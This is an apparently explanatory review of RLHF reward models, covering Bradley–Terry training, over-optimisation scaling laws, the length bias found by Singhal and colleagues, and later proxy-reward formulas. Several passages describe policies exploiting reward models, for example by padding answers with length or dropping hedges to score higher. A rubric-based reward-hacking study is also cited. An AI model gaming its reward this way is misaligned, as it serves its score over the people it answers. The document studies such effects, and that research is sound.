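# Simple Rewards, Learned Reward Models and What Human Preference Data Contains

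## How does a reward model learn from human choices, and what would count as matching it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

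*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how researchers once trained translation and summarisation systems on formulas that measured word overlap with a reference text, and some of those systems learned to produce disfluent text with high scores. Metrics learned from data reduced the problem, and reward models trained on human choices developed over the same period. More recently, several groups have returned to simple rewards, meaning scores from a hand-written rule or formula with no training on human choices. They used these in place of a learned reward model and obtained language models that judges rated nearly as good. What this result implies depends on what a reward model learns and what "nearly as good" means.

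### From two answers to one score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the method used for OpenAI's InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The result is called the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, and the later stages build on it. The contractors then ranked four to nine sampled answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairs of answers per prompt. A preference pair consists of the prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one.

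The usual reason for collecting comparisons, which Lambert gives in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, is that judging is far easier than writing. People can pick the better of two poems even when they could write neither. An AI judge can also make the choice, and in mathematics a program can mark the correct solution as better than the incorrect one.

The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer, the one that would pick the next word, swapped for a layer that outputs a single number. Nobody supplies that number as a target. Training uses only the choices, and the link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other one. The Bradley–Terry model is then

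$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers $y_w$. A gap of 1 in its favor raises this to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. The training loss for a pair is $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$, averaged over the dataset. The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point lower. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

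The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point separately. The gaps also add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. If people prefer C to A instead, no set of scores can fit their choices. Lambert lists such circular preferences among several ways in which real preferences violate the assumptions behind a single score, along with preferences that change over time or depend on how the question is framed.

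The loss doesn't specify why an answer won. We can illustrate this with four invented pairs and a scorer whose only input is the word count, at 0.1 points per word.

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Other answer | Words | Predicted chance of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra, chosen in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. | Canberra. | 11 and 1 | 73% |
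| How do I get red wine out of cotton? | Blot it, cover it with salt, then rinse with cold water. | Wash it. | 11 and 2 | 71% |
| Why is the sky blue? | Air scatters short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than long red ones. | Because it reflects the sea. | 12 and 5 | 67% |
| Is 91 a prime number? | No, 91 is 7 times 13. | Yes, 91 is prime, because no smaller number except 1 divides it evenly. | 6 and 13 | 33% |

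The scorer gets three of the four right, and its average loss is 0.54, against 0.69 for a coin flip. The sky pair is the interesting one. A person would choose that answer because it is true, yet the label fits a preference for length equally well, and only pairs like the one about 91 can pull the two explanations apart. If they are rare, a network under pressure to lower its loss can get a long way on length. Length is a surface feature, a property that can change while the substance of an answer stays the same. (Researchers have since run the experiment in earnest, with length as the entire reward. Others separate measurable preferences, the ways in which paired answers differ at all, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict the choice.)

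### Training on the score

With the reward model finished, the language model becomes the policy, the thing that reinforcement learning adjusts. It produces answers to fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, and the reward model scores them with no person involved. Training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to its answer and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the SFT model gives to the same answer. The subtracted part is the KL penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose an answer has become 20 times as likely as it was under the SFT model. The logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.05$,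 the value that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used in their main training runs, the answer pays a charge of 0.15 points. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives a practical reason for the charge: it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. Far from there, the scores are extrapolation.

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes an answer more likely when it scores higher than a helper network predicted, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no helper network. It samples several answers to one prompt and makes each more or less likely according to how its score compares with the group's average. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a version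 of GRPO that samples 16 answers per prompt. Neither algorithm depends on where the score comes from, so an experimenter can replace the reward model with a formula.

### Checks, rubrics and reward models in 2026

Labs already routinely use other scores. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass its tests, they use the result of that check as the reward. For open-ended tasks they often use a rubric, a written list of criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time before combining the verdicts into a score. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on checkable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage. These rewards can be simple. The one in *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a system for gathering information from the web, adds up a score for overlap with the known answer, a point for valid formatting and a point for using the browser,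 then subtracts a penalty for excessive length.

Learned reward models can score work that automatic checks can't. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque, while checkable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) described checkable rewards as the primary stage and RLHF as a separate, later stage for instruction-following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction. By October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* had merged the two stages, with each sample going to a checker or a reward model as appropriate. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, an OpenAI post by Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), still calls reward models, trained on millions of human judgements, the predominant mechanism within RLHF.

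Reward models have also become more sophisticated. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters that works through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. It still adjusts the reward for length and adds a bonus for conciseness.

### Three meanings of "match"

The studies that compare simple rewards with learned ones use "match" in three senses, and it's easy to slide from one to another.

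**Agreeing with the labels.** Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a scorer gives the preferred answer the higher score. The word counter above scores 75%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% on labellers whose data they had not, while the training labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If each labeller independently chose a shared verdict with the same probability, that probability would be about 84%, and no scorer could be expected to match more of the labels than that. Accuracy would then range from 50%, for guessing, to about 84%, so a few points matter more than they would if a scorer could reach 100%.

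A simple reward would also count as matching a learned reward model if it trained a policy whose answers were rated equally well. To test this, a human or AI judge, rather than the scorer, compares the policies' finished answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons that one policy wins, and it depends on the opponent. For example, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

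**Scores that rise with a gold reward model's.** Human labels are too expensive to collect at every step of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained policies against the smaller models. They could then measure "true" quality, as scored by the gold model, at any point in training.

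What they saw was over-optimisation. The score that the policy trained on kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and fell. For the simpler method of best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the system generates $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more data pushed the decline back. The KL penalty did less than one might hope: in these experiments it worked like stopping early, with no better gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings.

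Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They prove, for a stylised model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Optimising far beyond $K \approx \log M$ adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The formula fits their measurements well, but for the smallest reward model plain $\log M$ fits about as well, so the safer conclusion is that the gain grows far more slowly than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

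### Why one match does not bring the others

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model scores the preferred answer higher, but it ignores the size of the gap, which reinforcement learning depends on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow whenever a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy is likely to produce. Such a model can still rank every pair correctly, and its large gaps might only appear for answers that the policy almost never gives.

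They then built such a model by taking their ground-truth reward (another gold model) and compressing its scores without changing their order. It had 100% accuracy, but over the same training it raised the true reward more slowly than learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. For a while, training on some of those less accurate models even worked better than training on the ground truth. Accuracy still mattered in the long run, because policies trained on the less accurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes got worse. Sampled answers often differ a good deal in length, so a simple reward such as word count probably gives them widely spread scores and could train a policy quickly even with modest accuracy.

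Equally good policies also do not imply equally accurate reward models. Malik and colleagues trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Among the reward models compatible with the policy, scores on their accuracy benchmark ran from 49.8 to 68.5 (random guessing would earn about 25 on most of it), yet the resulting policies had about the same average score across nine tasks. Some of the benchmark's top scorers produced worse policies because they descended from a different base model than the policy. With best-of-$n$ sampling, however, benchmark scores and results correlated at 0.87 across 113 reward models. Since learned reward models of quite different accuracy can tie after PPO, a tie between a simple reward and a learned one is weak evidence that the two would rank answers alike.

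A gold reward model is the truth only because the experimenter chose to treat it that way. It was also trained on somebody's choices, and if it scores long answers too highly, a length reward will rise with it for that reason. New judges may also disagree entirely with a trusted scorer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges using a rubric that omitted important failures preferred the trained policy, while judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training.

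A reported match between two rewards also holds only for the amount of optimisation tested. Gold scores rise before they fall, so two rewards can give similar results in a short run and different results in a longer one. A study that stops when one reward's gold score peaks has not measured how the other's changes with further optimisation.

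## How much of the benefit comes from longer answers?

Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF. Researchers had noticed this for years and mostly dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) asked whether the extra length might account for most of the improvement from RLHF.

Singhal and colleagues used three preference datasets. WebGPT has about 19,600 pairs of long answers to open-ended questions, labeled by people. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange sites, and the answer with more upvotes is labeled as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, which a language model wrote under different instructions. One instruction was meant to produce a better reply and the other a worse one, for example by requesting unhelpful output, and the first reply is labeled as preferred without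 any judging. All the models started from Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta. Singhal and colleagues judged the outputs on 500 held-out prompts per dataset with AlpacaFarm, then a popular substitute for human raters, which queries 12 simulated "annotators" built on OpenAI models.

As expected, ordinary PPO with a learned reward model produced longer answers that the judges preferred. The average answer grew from 100 tokens (the word-pieces in which language models process text) to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The judges preferred the new answers to the SFT model's in 58%, 58% and 63% of comparisons, respectively. A simple reward therefore had to match only a modest gain of 8 to 13 points over an even split.

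For a WebGPT prompt about why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model's answer was one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the answer was seven sentences long, included medication and lifestyle changes, and ended with the conclusion that it is mostly a matter of "choice and comfort".

### Comparing answers of equal length

To separate the effect of length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from the SFT model and the trained policy by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the trained policy's. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and called the result the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the overall rise in reward gives the share of the improvement that remains at equal length.

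The overall gain can be much larger than the gain at equal length. Suppose the SFT model writes 90 short answers that average 0 points and 10 long ones that average 1, while the trained policy writes 10 short answers that average 0.05 and 90 long ones that average 1.05. The overall average rises by 0.85, from 0.10 to 0.95, but the average within each length bucket rises by only 0.05. About 6% of the improvement therefore remains at equal length, and the rest comes from writing more long answers.

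The real shares were 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks, because when the average answer more than doubles in length, few buckets contain answers from both models, and the comparison depends on those few. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the policy's answers closer in length to the SFT model's. The share rose to 15% on WebGPT, fell to 19% on RLCD and stayed near 56% on Stack. For WebGPT, 15% is probably the better estimate, although the total gain in that run was small (0.20 points against 0.82). Stack has a different problem, because its SFT answers were already close to the maximum length and the policy had little room to gain by writing more.

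The test also counts any improvement that comes with a longer answer as an effect of length. Another WebGPT prompt is a question about which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained why at some length. An improvement like that moves an answer from a short bucket to a long one, so most of the reward for it counts as a length effect. The shares therefore show how the reward went up, but not whether the extra tokens were padding.

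### A reward that only counts tokens

The second experiment avoids this problem, because it removes the reward model altogether. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with the reward

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $\text{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $L$ is a target length, which they set to 156 on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. Nothing else about the answer matters, and neither does the prompt.

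With $L = 156$, an answer of 100 tokens (the SFT model's average on WebGPT) earns 0.64. An answer of exactly 156 tokens earns the maximum of 1. Beyond that the reward falls as fast as it rose, so a 230-token answer, the average under ordinary PPO, earns only 0.53, and one of 312 tokens earns nothing. The formula therefore rewards hitting a target, which matters because a later experiment found that an uncapped length reward makes the policy collapse. (On WebGPT, 156 tokens was also the maximum length during training, so the falling half of the formula probably never came into play there.)

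The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with the average length in tokens in brackets. The last two rows are controls.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
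| Longest of 8 samples from the SFT model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The first two rows show the result that made the paper well known. On all three datasets, a formula that doesn't depend on an answer's content produced about the same win rate as a network trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs.

Even if the learned reward model were a few points better than the formula, their win rates could easily look about the same. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus four points, which is large beside gains of 8 to 13 points. The table also compares each policy with the SFT model, and two policies that beat that model equally often could still differ if a judge compared them directly.

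The RLCD column is still hard to dismiss. The reward model there had a pairwise accuracy of 80%, compared with 63% for always choosing the longer answer. The extra 17 points made no visible difference to the trained policy.

Training on the length reward improved something in the answers besides their length, although the reward measured nothing else. If the judges just liked long answers, the control that picked the longest of eight samples should have done well. It did on Stack, but on WebGPT and RLCD it gained almost nothing or lost slightly, even though its answers were longer than those of the policy trained on the length reward. That policy's WebGPT answers were only 18 tokens longer than the SFT model's, which is hardly enough for a bias towards length to explain a 56% win rate. Such a bias may still have helped elsewhere, and Singhal and colleagues warn that their judges might have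 one.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. The easiest way for a model to reach a target length is to repeat itself, but the SFT model would rarely write repetitive text, so the penalty discourages repetition. The trained model instead writes longer answers that are already likely under the SFT model, and these tend to be more descriptive. The run without the penalty fits this account. On RLCD its answers reached 163 tokens and its win rate dropped to 51%. On WebGPT the drop from 56% to 53% is within the noise, and on Stack there was hardly any drop, so the evidence comes mainly from RLCD. The longest-of-8 result may have a related cause, since the longest of several samples is sometimes one where generation went wrong.

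It is therefore fair to say that a length reward reproduces the gains of RLHF on these three datasets. That doesn't mean RLHF's gains come only from longer answers, because longer answers don't account for all of the length reward's own gains.

### What happens when length is held down

If reward rises mainly through length, blocking that route should either push the policy towards other improvements or stop it improving. Singhal and colleagues tried several ways of doing so. The most direct was a length penalty, which replaced the reward $R$ with

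$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\text{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here $N$ is close to the SFT model's average length and $\sigma$ is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the rewards, so an answer twice as long as $N$ loses one standard deviation. Training with this penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack, where the reward didn't rise. It partly worked on RLCD. The average answer shrank from 94 tokens to 72, and the judges preferred the new policy to the ordinary PPO policy 44% of the time. They preferred the SFT model to the ordinary PPO policy 37% of the time, so the new policy kept part of PPO's gain over the SFT model.

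Other adjustments to PPO, such as a larger KL penalty or rescaling the rewards in each batch, also shortened the answers in most cases. None of them brought the average length down to the SFT model's, and all of them earned less reward than ordinary PPO. But less reward did not always mean worse answers. With rescaled rewards on WebGPT, answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and the policy won 49% of its comparisons with ordinary PPO, so the judges showed no detectable preference for the longer answers.

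Because the tendency persisted through every change to PPO, Singhal and colleagues turned to the reward model and its data. They sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and score, and averaged it over prompts. The table shows pairwise accuracy followed by this correlation.

| Training data for the reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
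| Length-balanced pairs | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Original pairs plus random pairings | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing a dataset by length means discarding pairs until the preferred answer is, say, 20 tokens longer as often as it is 20 tokens shorter. A reward model trained on the balanced WebGPT data did barely better than chance. The drop in accuracy suggests that the original model had learned little beyond length, though some of the drop may come from having fewer training pairs.

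On Stack, by contrast, the balanced reward model kept an accuracy of 62% with almost no link to length. The policy trained on it wrote answers of 148 tokens on average, 55 fewer than the SFT model, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. This result is the strongest evidence in the study that preference data contains a usable signal apart from length, but it gets far less attention than the length-only reward.

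The random pairings have no obvious connection with length. Each one labels a rejected answer as better than a good answer to a different prompt, so the reward model has to learn whether an answer fits its question. Adding 25% of such pairs reduced the correlation with length on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. The resulting policies had win rates against ordinary PPO of 58% on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD. So on RLCD, a reward model that was equally accurate and less dependent on length produced a worse policy.

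### From a weak bias to a strong one

Length predicts the preference labels poorly. Always choosing the longer answer agrees with 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. It seems odd that a 56% tendency in the data leads to a correlation of 0.72 between length and the reward model's scores.

Part of the answer is that the two numbers measure different things. Suppose a network trained on WebGPT has learned to use only which answer is longer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its loss is lowest when it scores the longer answer $\ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.23$ points above the shorter one, because that gap predicts a 55.7% chance of winning. Its average loss is then 0.687, against 0.693 for a coin flip. It has learned almost nothing about people's choices, even though length completely determines its scores. The correlation with length falls only if the network also learns other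 things that make its scores vary.

A correlation of 0.72 means length accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores among answers to one prompt ($0.72^2 = 0.52$). The other half comes from everything unrelated to length that the WebGPT reward model had picked up.

Reinforcement learning then exploits this gap. Although 0.23 is small, the policy can gain it on any prompt without any knowledge of the subject, whereas it can gain the reward for being right about magnets only by answering correctly.

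To find out why the reward models had learned so little besides length, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded, for every training pair, the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. For most pairs this margin stayed near zero throughout, so the model barely distinguished the two answers. They then grouped the pairs by average margin and checked how often the preferred answer was the longer one. The two were closely related. The preferred answer was usually longer in pairs with large positive margins and shorter in pairs with large negative ones, which means that the model usually gave the longer answer the higher score in both groups.

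The network's confident mistakes are stronger evidence that it relies on length than its confident correct judgements. If good answers tend to be long, a network that recognised good answers would also be confidently right about long ones, but it would have no reason to be confidently wrong specifically when the better answer was short. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of "easy" pairs, in which length happens to give the right answer, may dominate training because the network learns so little from the rest, a puzzle that later studies of memorisation take up.

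This can't be the full explanation. Balancing the RLCD data by length only lowered its correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. The RLCD reward model may have learned a real feature of helpful replies that longer samples usually have more of.

The paper's appendix tests the pattern in other settings. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than the one with 7 billion. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT. But when a reward model was trained on harmlessness judgements, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, and PPO with that model did not produce longer answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so the direction of the length bias depends on what people were judging.

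### Later evidence on the data and the reward models

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also found a strong correlation between length and score, in 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. The dataset itself shows little preference for longer answers. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) tested simple rules on several datasets. On Anthropic's, choosing the longer answer picked the preferred one only 52% of the time.

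The same rule did much better on other datasets, scoring 70% on human judgements from MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots, and 57% on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. The figure rose to 67% on a re-scored version of UltraFeedback, which averages GPT-4's ratings on separate criteria instead of using its overall score. That version also drew the rejected answers at random, which may account for some of the increase. So the size of the bias depends partly on the method used to turn ratings into pairs.

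Two studies from 2024 removed the influence of length from reward models and got improvements, so the models must have learned more than length. *ODIN* (2024) trained a reward model with two outputs, one that tracked length and one that was unrelated to it, while their sum had to predict people's choices. It then discarded the length output and ran reinforcement learning on the other. This produced better policies than an ordinary reward model did when the policies were compared at equal average length, which keeps a judge's preference for long answers from affecting the result. A tuned length penalty also helped, but less. A larger KL penalty kept answers short but made them worse.

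In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) corrected a reward model's scores without changing the model itself. They estimated the average score of answers at each length and subtracted it. Across 33 reward models, this raised results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 3.11 points on average. The method assumes that long answers are on average no better than short ones. Where that is false, it removes real information about quality, so the gain suggests that most of what it removed was bias, at least on that benchmark. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also fits a curve for the effect of length, on the grounds that earlier corrections typically assumed a straight line or no particular shape.

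### Correlation or cause?

These correlations don't show whether a reward model responds to length itself or to something that long answers tend to have. To test this, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o rewrite short answers to be longer, with instructions to change nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed typos and tidied the wording, so comparing the originals with the rewrites would be misleading. *RATE* therefore had GPT-4o shorten the longer versions again and compared the two sets of rewrites, both of which had received the same tidying.

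Reber and colleagues tested the method by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing average scores made the reward model appear to penalise opening vowels, but the double rewrite correctly showed almost no effect. When they used the double rewrite on several leading reward models of 2024, they found a much smaller effect of length than comparing averages had suggested. They write that "length bias" may come mainly from careless measurement.

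That corrects how people read correlations like 0.72, but it addresses only part of Singhal and colleagues' case. Reber and colleagues tested newer reward models, which may have been less biased toward length. Rewriting methods also have no bearing on the length-only reward, because length alone determines that reward.

### Newer reward models

By 2026, some of the best open reward models had become biased towards shorter answers instead of longer ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by giving them a choice between a wrong answer and a correct one to school mathematics problems. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average, about as long as the wrong one) or padded to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher.

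| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers of equal length, and appears to work only when the correct answer is longer. The other four do worse when the correct answer is verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. It's reasonable to lower the score of a correct answer that takes 477 words to solve a school problem, but not to rank it below a wrong answer.

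Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt, as Singhal and colleagues had done. The four newer models ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and were all close to zero on the mathematics problems. These correlations are much lower than the 0.55 to 0.72 reported in 2023. But DeBERTa, which has an obvious length bias, reached only 0.17 and 0.30 on the same two tests, so some of the fall must come from the different prompts and answers. It is unclear how much comes from better reward models.

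The correlation also depends heavily on whether it is computed within prompts or across a whole benchmark. On the same AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation for the five models was 0.10 within prompts and 0.32 when Fein and colleagues pooled all the prompts. Pooling mixes in differences between prompts, and questions that call for long answers may get higher scores. GRPO and best-of-$n$ sampling compare answers to one prompt, so the within-prompt figure is the relevant one for them. The correction by Huang and colleagues reduced the pooled figure to 0.04 but left the within-prompt figure at 0.12. For all four newer models, it turned the correlation negative or made it more negative.

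The same distinction helps interpret a more alarming result. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard reward model on the Skywork preference data, which has no explicit preference for length, and found a correlation of 0.53 between length and score on the RM-Bench benchmark. The paper's proposed method lowered it only to 0.47. The 0.53 appears to be a pooled figure, so it shows that standard training can still produce a strong overall link with length, but not that the link among answers to the same prompt is as strong as it was in 2023.

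Training with a length penalty now works without trouble, at least in one recent experiment, but it has side effects that a win rate could easily miss. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model by GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting a penalty for every token. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes.

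Their explanation is that hedges take up tokens and reward models already score them low. Fein and colleagues had found that putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer made the reward models choose it over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. A policy that has to save tokens can therefore drop such phrases and also score higher. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, since leaving out a hedge doesn't make an answer wrong. Perhaps some of the missing tokens had been helping the model work out what to say. The choices of the simulated judges in 2023 showed no harm from cutting a hundred tokens from the WebGPT answers, but those judges only chose between whole answers, so the results may not have reflected a loss of this kind.

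## What has to be added to length to track a strong reward model?

In 2023, a reward based only on token count did about as well as learned reward models, but the training runs were short and the formula included a target length. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) removed the target and trained for much longer. The length reward then failed, so they added interpretable features until the formula worked.

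They call the method "reverse reward engineering" because it works backwards from a gold reward model whose scoring criteria can't be inspected directly. They write a reward formula and train a policy on it with PPO for up to 5,000 steps. Every 500 steps, they collect the policy's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts and score them with both the formula and the gold model. The formula succeeds if the two average scores rise together until the end of the run, and fails if over-optimisation makes the gold score start to fall.

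The gold model was StarlingRM-34B, then one of the strongest open reward models. Kim and Seo used two sets of about 20,000 training prompts. For the prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset (Anthropic-HH), they built the policy on Llama-2-7B. For those from AlpacaFarm, they started with AlpacaFarm's own SFT model.

### Building the formula

The length incentive is

$$\text{LI}(y) = \frac{\text{number of words in } y}{100}$$

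so 100 words earn 1 point and 300 words earn 3. The only ceiling is the maximum output length during training, which was 512 or 768 tokens.

Early runs on length alone produced repetitive text, so Kim and Seo added a repetition penalty,

$$\text{RP}(y) = \frac{\text{number of distinct trigrams in } y}{\text{number of trigrams in } y}$$

where a trigram is a run of three consecutive words. It equals 1 if no trigram occurs twice. They multiply it by the length incentive, and since an answer of $n$ words has $n-2$ trigrams, the product is very nearly the number of distinct trigrams divided by 100. Pasting in the same paragraph a second time doubles the length and roughly halves the ratio, so it earns almost nothing.

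Neither part depends on the prompt, and a policy could score well on both with a long, varied essay about something else. The next ingredient is query relevance,

$$\text{QR}(x,y) = M(x)\cdot M(y)$$

where $M$ is Contriever, a network built for search. It turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts about related things usually get similar lists. The dot product of two lists measures how similar they are.

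Contriever computes its embedding by averaging over the tokens of a text. If $h_i$ is the list for the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, and we ignore the difference between tokens and words, then

$$\text{LI}(y)\cdot\text{QR}(x,y) \approx \frac{n}{100}\cdot M(x)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x)\cdot h_i$$

Length times relevance is therefore roughly the amount of on-topic text. A longer answer still gets a higher reward, as long as the extra words are on topic.

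Here is an example with invented numbers. The prompt is "How can I make a good first impression?", and the rambling answer repeats itself and drifts into the history of handshakes.

| | Focused answer | Rambling answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 120 | 300 |
| LI | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| RP | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| LI · RP | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| QR | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| LI · RP · QR | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The rambling answer wins easily on length, and it still wins after the repetition penalty. Only relevance puts the focused answer ahead.

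For some prompts, length is the wrong thing to reward at all. Someone who asks how many films are in the *Fast and Furious* series wants a number. Kim and Seo had GPT-4 label every prompt as open-ended, meaning that the answer could be almost anything, or closed-ended, meaning that it should be consistent and constrained. For closed-ended prompts they dropped the length incentive and rewarded similarity to a reference answer $y^*$ from the dataset, $\text{AR}(y^*,y) = M(y^*)\cdot M(y)$. The complete formula, which they call the reverse engineered reward, is

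$$\text{RER} = \begin{cases} \text{LI}(y)\cdot\text{RP}(y)\cdot\text{QR}(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is open-ended}\\ \text{RP}(y)\cdot F(\text{AR}(y^*,y)) & \text{if the prompt is closed-ended}\end{cases}$$

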